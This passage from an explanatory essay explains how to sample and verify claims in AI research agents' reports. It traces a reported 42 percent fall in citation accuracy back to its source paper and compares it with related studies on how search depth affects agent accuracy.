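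Nobody can put an exact value on a death or a loss of public trust, and *p* is usually a guess. The published rates of failed citations are only a rough guide to *p*, since a claim with a bad citation may still be true. But the rule works without precise numbers when the two savings differ by a factor of 2,000.

### What a random sample can show

If 5 percent of a report's claims are wrong, a claim picked at random has a 95 percent chance of being right. The chance that *n* such claims are all right is 0.95<sup>*n*</sup>, which first drops below 5 percent at *n* = 59. So 59 random checks give the adviser a 95 percent chance of meeting at least one error. Rarer errors take more checks:

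| Share of claims that are wrong | Checks for a 95% chance of meeting one |
|---|---|
| 20% | 14 |
| 10% | 29 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 2% | 149 |
| 1% | 299 |

These numbers assume a very long report. In a report with 200 claims, ten of them wrong, 51 checks are enough, because each time the adviser checks a claim and finds it correct, the errors make up a larger share of the claims that remain.

The same arithmetic also gives an upper limit on the error rate. If *n* random checks find no errors, the rate is probably below 3/*n*, at 95 percent confidence, so 60 clean checks put the limit at 5 percent. Drug-safety specialists call this the rule of three, and according to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, they use it to set an upper limit on the risk of a side effect that no trial participant had. One error in 60 checks would raise the limit to just under 8 percent.

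*Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises anyone who reads that a drug had no side effects to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked for them. The same question applies to fact-checking. In *DeepFact*, specialists working alone missed between 28 and 47 percent of the planted errors. A checker who catches only 60 percent of errors needs 99 clean checks, instead of 59, to put the error rate below 5 percent. After 60 clean checks, that person can only put it below about 8 percent.

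Checking only a few claims reveals little about whether a report is sound. Bańka and Chudziak (2026), in *More Claims, Less Evidence*, consider a set of 80-claim reports, half of which are entirely sound and half of which contain two false claims each. Someone who checks five random claims will find nothing wrong in 88 percent of the bad reports, so a clean result raises the chance that a report is sound only from 50 to 53 percent. Raising it to 90 percent takes 53 checks that find no errors. If the reports have ten claims, with two still false in the bad ones, seven such checks are enough. Bańka and Chudziak assume a checker who never errs, so real checkers would need more. People who commission reports can make checking easier by asking for short ones, because true but unnecessary claims make the false ones harder to find.

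Finding no errors in a sample doesn't show that any particular claim outside it is true. A report of 200 claims with an error rate just under 5 percent could still contain nine false ones, and one of those could be the location of the fires.

The sample also has to be random. The adviser can number the claims and let a program pick, instead of checking only those in the first few pages. If the adviser finds an error in the sample, they then check the other claims from the same source or the same agent's note.

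### When there is no time to check

Officials may object that checking delays urgent decisions, and that delay can kill people too. They are sometimes right, because waiting for a check can do more harm than the check would prevent.

Bańka and Chudziak's threshold for accepting a report also works for a single claim. If acting on a true claim gains *V* and acting on a false one loses *L*, acting is better than doing nothing when the chance that the claim is true is at least *L*/(*V* + *L*). Suppose an agent warns a hospital that one of its chargers can overheat. Unplugging it for the night costs $500 if the warning is false and prevents $50,000 of damage if it is true. The threshold is 500/50,500, or about 1 percent, so the hospital should unplug the charger at once and check the warning in the morning.

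If boarding a foreign ship on a false report did 50 times as much harm as boarding on a true one did good, the report would have to be more than 50/51, or about 98 percent, likely to be true to justify boarding. A chatbot's unconfirmed inference is much less reliable than that.

Time pressure makes waiting more harmful, but it doesn't change the chance that the claim is true. People in a hurry are more likely to mistake three copies of one report for three independent reports, and so to overestimate that chance.

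Acting on an unverified claim is justified when waiting would do serious harm and the action is easy to undo. Whoever gives the order should say in it that the claim is unverified, and should set the order to lapse at a fixed time unless somebody confirms the claim. If the action can't be undone, it is worth checking the claim the decision most depends on, even if there are only a few minutes to do it.

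Urgency is also a weaker excuse for not checking than it seems. West Midlands Police had eight days between the first decision to exclude the Maccabi fans and the report that cited the invented match, which was plenty of time to check whether the match had taken place.

### Tracing a 42 percent fall

In this hypothetical example, an AI company's safety team uses research agents to look for evidence of danger in new AI systems, and it is considering a limit on their searches. One agent reports a real statistic, that "more searching cuts citation accuracy by 42%". The decision depends on this figure because the team has no other reason to set a limit.

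The agent cites two web pages that trace back to the same source. One is the paper *Cited but Not Verified*, by Onweller and colleagues, and the other is a list of new research papers that reprints the paper's abstract.

According to the abstract, the fact-check score "drops by approximately 42% on average across two frontier models" as tool calls increase from 2 to 150. A tool call is one use of a tool, such as running a search or opening a page. The agent left out the two models, the range of tool calls and the word "average", and it changed tool calls to searches.

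The next step is to find the numbers behind the average. Onweller and colleagues ran GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 with seven different limits on the number of tool calls. The table gives the share of citations that passed the fact check, with the average of the two models in the last column.

| Limit on tool calls | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 78.6% | 80.0% | 79.3% |
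| 10 | 45.9% | 74.4% | 60.2% |
| 30 | 43.0% | 69.2% | 56.1% |
| 50 | 38.0% | 61.2% | 49.6% |
| 70 | 35.5% | 61.7% | 48.6% |
| 100 | 37.2% | 58.7% | 48.0% |
| 150 | 16.7% | 57.9% | 37.3% |

GPT-5.4's accuracy fell by 61.9 percentage points and Claude's by 22.1, an average of 42.0. The abstract's "42%" is therefore correct if it means percentage points. But most people who read that accuracy fell by 42 percent will think it lost 42 percent of its starting value. Measured that way, GPT-5.4's accuracy fell by 79 percent and Claude's by 28 percent, and the average score fell by 53 percent. The body of the paper has the same ambiguity, since it gives the two falls as "62%" and "22%".

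The choice of end points matters even more. More than half of GPT-5.4's fall came between 2 and 10 calls, and another third came between 100 and 150. With two calls, an agent can only run one search and open one page. Between 10 and 100 calls, a more realistic range for the team, the average fell by about 12 points.

### How solid are the numbers?

The paper doesn't give the number of citations behind each score, but the percentages suggest it may be small. GPT-5.4's 78.6 percent at two calls equals 11 out of 14, and among totals below 100, only multiples of 14 can produce that figure. Claude's 80.0 percent could be four out of five. If GPT-5.4's score does come from 14 citations, the true rate could be anywhere from about 52 to 92 percent. The comparison's starting point may therefore be its least certain part.

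The results at higher tool-call limits have a problem too. GPT-5.4 scored 47.7 percent in the paper's main comparison of 14 models, higher than its score at any limit of 10 calls or more. Yet the leading models in that comparison made between 73 and 211 tool calls. Different questions might explain the gap, but the paper doesn't discuss it.

Onweller and colleagues attribute the decline to information overload, in which a model with more sources mixes up their facts. This is plausible, but the decline could also come from their program testing each citation alone. That can understate accuracy when a claim combines several sources, as *A Tale of Two Graphs* (2026) points out. An agent that has read more may combine more sources in each sentence, so its score could fall even if it used them as carefully as before. Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2026) also found in *FS-Researcher* that GPT-5 tends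 to group several citations at the end of a paragraph, which they suspect lowers its measured accuracy.

The experiment also depends on a single LLM judge, and automated scoring can go badly wrong. *Single-Round Vector RAG vs an LLM-Compiled Wiki* (Cochran, 2026) compared two ways of answering questions from 24 papers. The first scoring run checked one system's claims against only the first 1,500 characters of the cited evidence, and the scorer agreed with two human annotators on 50 to 54 percent of 100 claims. Correcting the error raised agreement to 65 to 69 percent, and the study could no longer establish that either system's citations were better supported. A similar error in the search-depth experiment could create a false decline if agents cite longer documents when they search more.

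### Looking for independent tests

Having another group repeat the experiment with different models and a human judge would settle more than reading the paper further. The most similar studies differ from this experiment in several ways, and none found a drop of tens of points.

In *LegalCiteTrust* (Li, Xie and colleagues, 2026), the model Qwen3.6-plus wrote 72 reports on Chinese law with progressively more search tools. The researchers scored each citation from 0 to 1 by whether the source exists, is described faithfully in the report and supports the claim.

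| Tools | Calls per report | Citation trust | Legal evidence supplied |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.774 | 0.315 |
| Law search | about 2 | 0.795 | 0.343 |
| Law and case search | about 4 | 0.743 | 0.486 |
| Law, case and web search | about 6 | 0.744 | 0.420 |

Citations became slightly less reliable once the model could search for cases, but the reports contained much more legal evidence. Court cases may be harder to cite correctly than statutes, so we can't conclude that the number of searches caused the drop.

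In *MagTrace*, Sun and Peng (2026) asked Claude Sonnet 5 how the magnetic moments are arranged in 18 materials. The model scored 0.676 out of 1 when given the abstracts from one search, and 0.839 as an agent that could search and read over up to 16 rounds. But citations make up only 15 percent of that score and the rest measures the answers, so a higher score doesn't necessarily mean better citations. The agent also had other advantages, including a program that checked its citations and sent the answer back once if any broke the rules.

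A search limit could make the agents miss things. Other studies measured whether more searching improves the answers. In *LiveNewsBench* (2026), raising the limit from one search to seven improved every model's results on recent news, by 4 to 64.5 percent. Some of the largest gains came from open models that broke the required format when they had only one search. Zhu and colleagues gave GPT-5 between three and ten rounds of research on ten questions, and its reports improved with more rounds in everything except readability.

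The benefit of more searching seems to shrink after the first few searches, at least for some models. In *K-BrowseComp* (2026), a test of Korean web research, doubling the limit from 10 to 20 calls changed accuracy by −1 and +4 percent for the two models. In *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?* (2026), returning 20 results per search instead of five changed accuracy by half a point, with a 95 percent interval from −5 to +6. But *DeepStress* (2026) found that models set to reason at length still benefited from limits above 50 calls.

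More searching can also do another kind of harm. According to *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* (2026), search improved accuracy on answerable questions by an average of 24.0 percent but made models 12.8 percent worse at declining to answer unanswerable ones. An agent that never reports finding nothing is a problem for a team looking for evidence of danger.

### What the team may conclude

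The team can accurately write that, in one test of two models, fewer citations passed an automated fact check with a limit of 150 tool calls than with a limit of two, and that more searching doesn't guarantee better citations. It can't predict how much accuracy its own agents would lose, particularly if they run on newer models, and it shouldn't use this table to choose a limit.

A limit on searches might work against the team, because opening a page is also a tool call, and an agent running out of calls may stop reading pages and rely on search snippets. A shorter search could also miss a warning the team needs if it appears in only one document.

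Making the agents read more of each source is a better first step. *On-Device Deep Research at 4B* (2026) tested a small model that runs on a laptop and found that its claims were better supported when it was given more of each source. The extra text was only about 235 tokens (the short pieces of text that models process). Singha Roy and colleagues likewise found fewer overstated conclusions when they gave two larger models the full documents.

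The team can also test its own agents by running the same questions with limits of 10 and 100 calls, and having people judge the citations without knowing which limit applied. With 60 citations from each setting, the margin of error on the difference is about 18 percentage points, which is small enough to detect a drop as large as GPT-5.4's. Reliably detecting a 12-point drop would take about 270 citations per setting, or 36 hours of checking in total at four minutes per citation. Citations from the same report tend to share errors, so the team would need somewhat more than that. The team should also count how many important facts each setting misses.

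### A record for each decisive claim

Whoever checks a decisive claim should leave a record short enough for the person who makes the decision to read. The team's record for the traced statistic might look like this:

| Entry | Content |
|---|---|
| Claim as used | In one test, the share of citations that passed an automated fact check fell from 78.6% to 16.7% for GPT-5.4 and from 80.0% to 57.9% for Claude Opus 4.6 as the limit rose from 2 to 150 tool calls |
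| Exact passage | The first and last rows of the paper's two search-depth tables, copied in full |
| Saved copy | The paper as a PDF, with the download date and hash |
| Origin | An experiment by Onweller and colleagues at PricewaterhouseCoopers; the listing page is a copy of the abstract |
| Independent support | None for the size of the fall; Li and colleagues found a small decline under different conditions, and Sun and Peng found a higher overall score with more searching, but that score mostly measures answers, not citations |
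| Checker | Name, date, and a note that the checker recalculated the averages |
| Remaining doubt | Two models, one LLM judge, an unknown number of citations per score, and a scoring method that may penalise grouped citations |
| Decision, and what would reverse it | No limit for now; the team will set one if its own test shows a fall of at least 10 points between 10 and 100 calls and no increase in missed facts |

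The first entry has to be accurate on its own, because people tend to copy the claim without the rest of the record. The last entry gives the team a result to watch for, and it is best written before the test, while nobody knows which answer the result will support.
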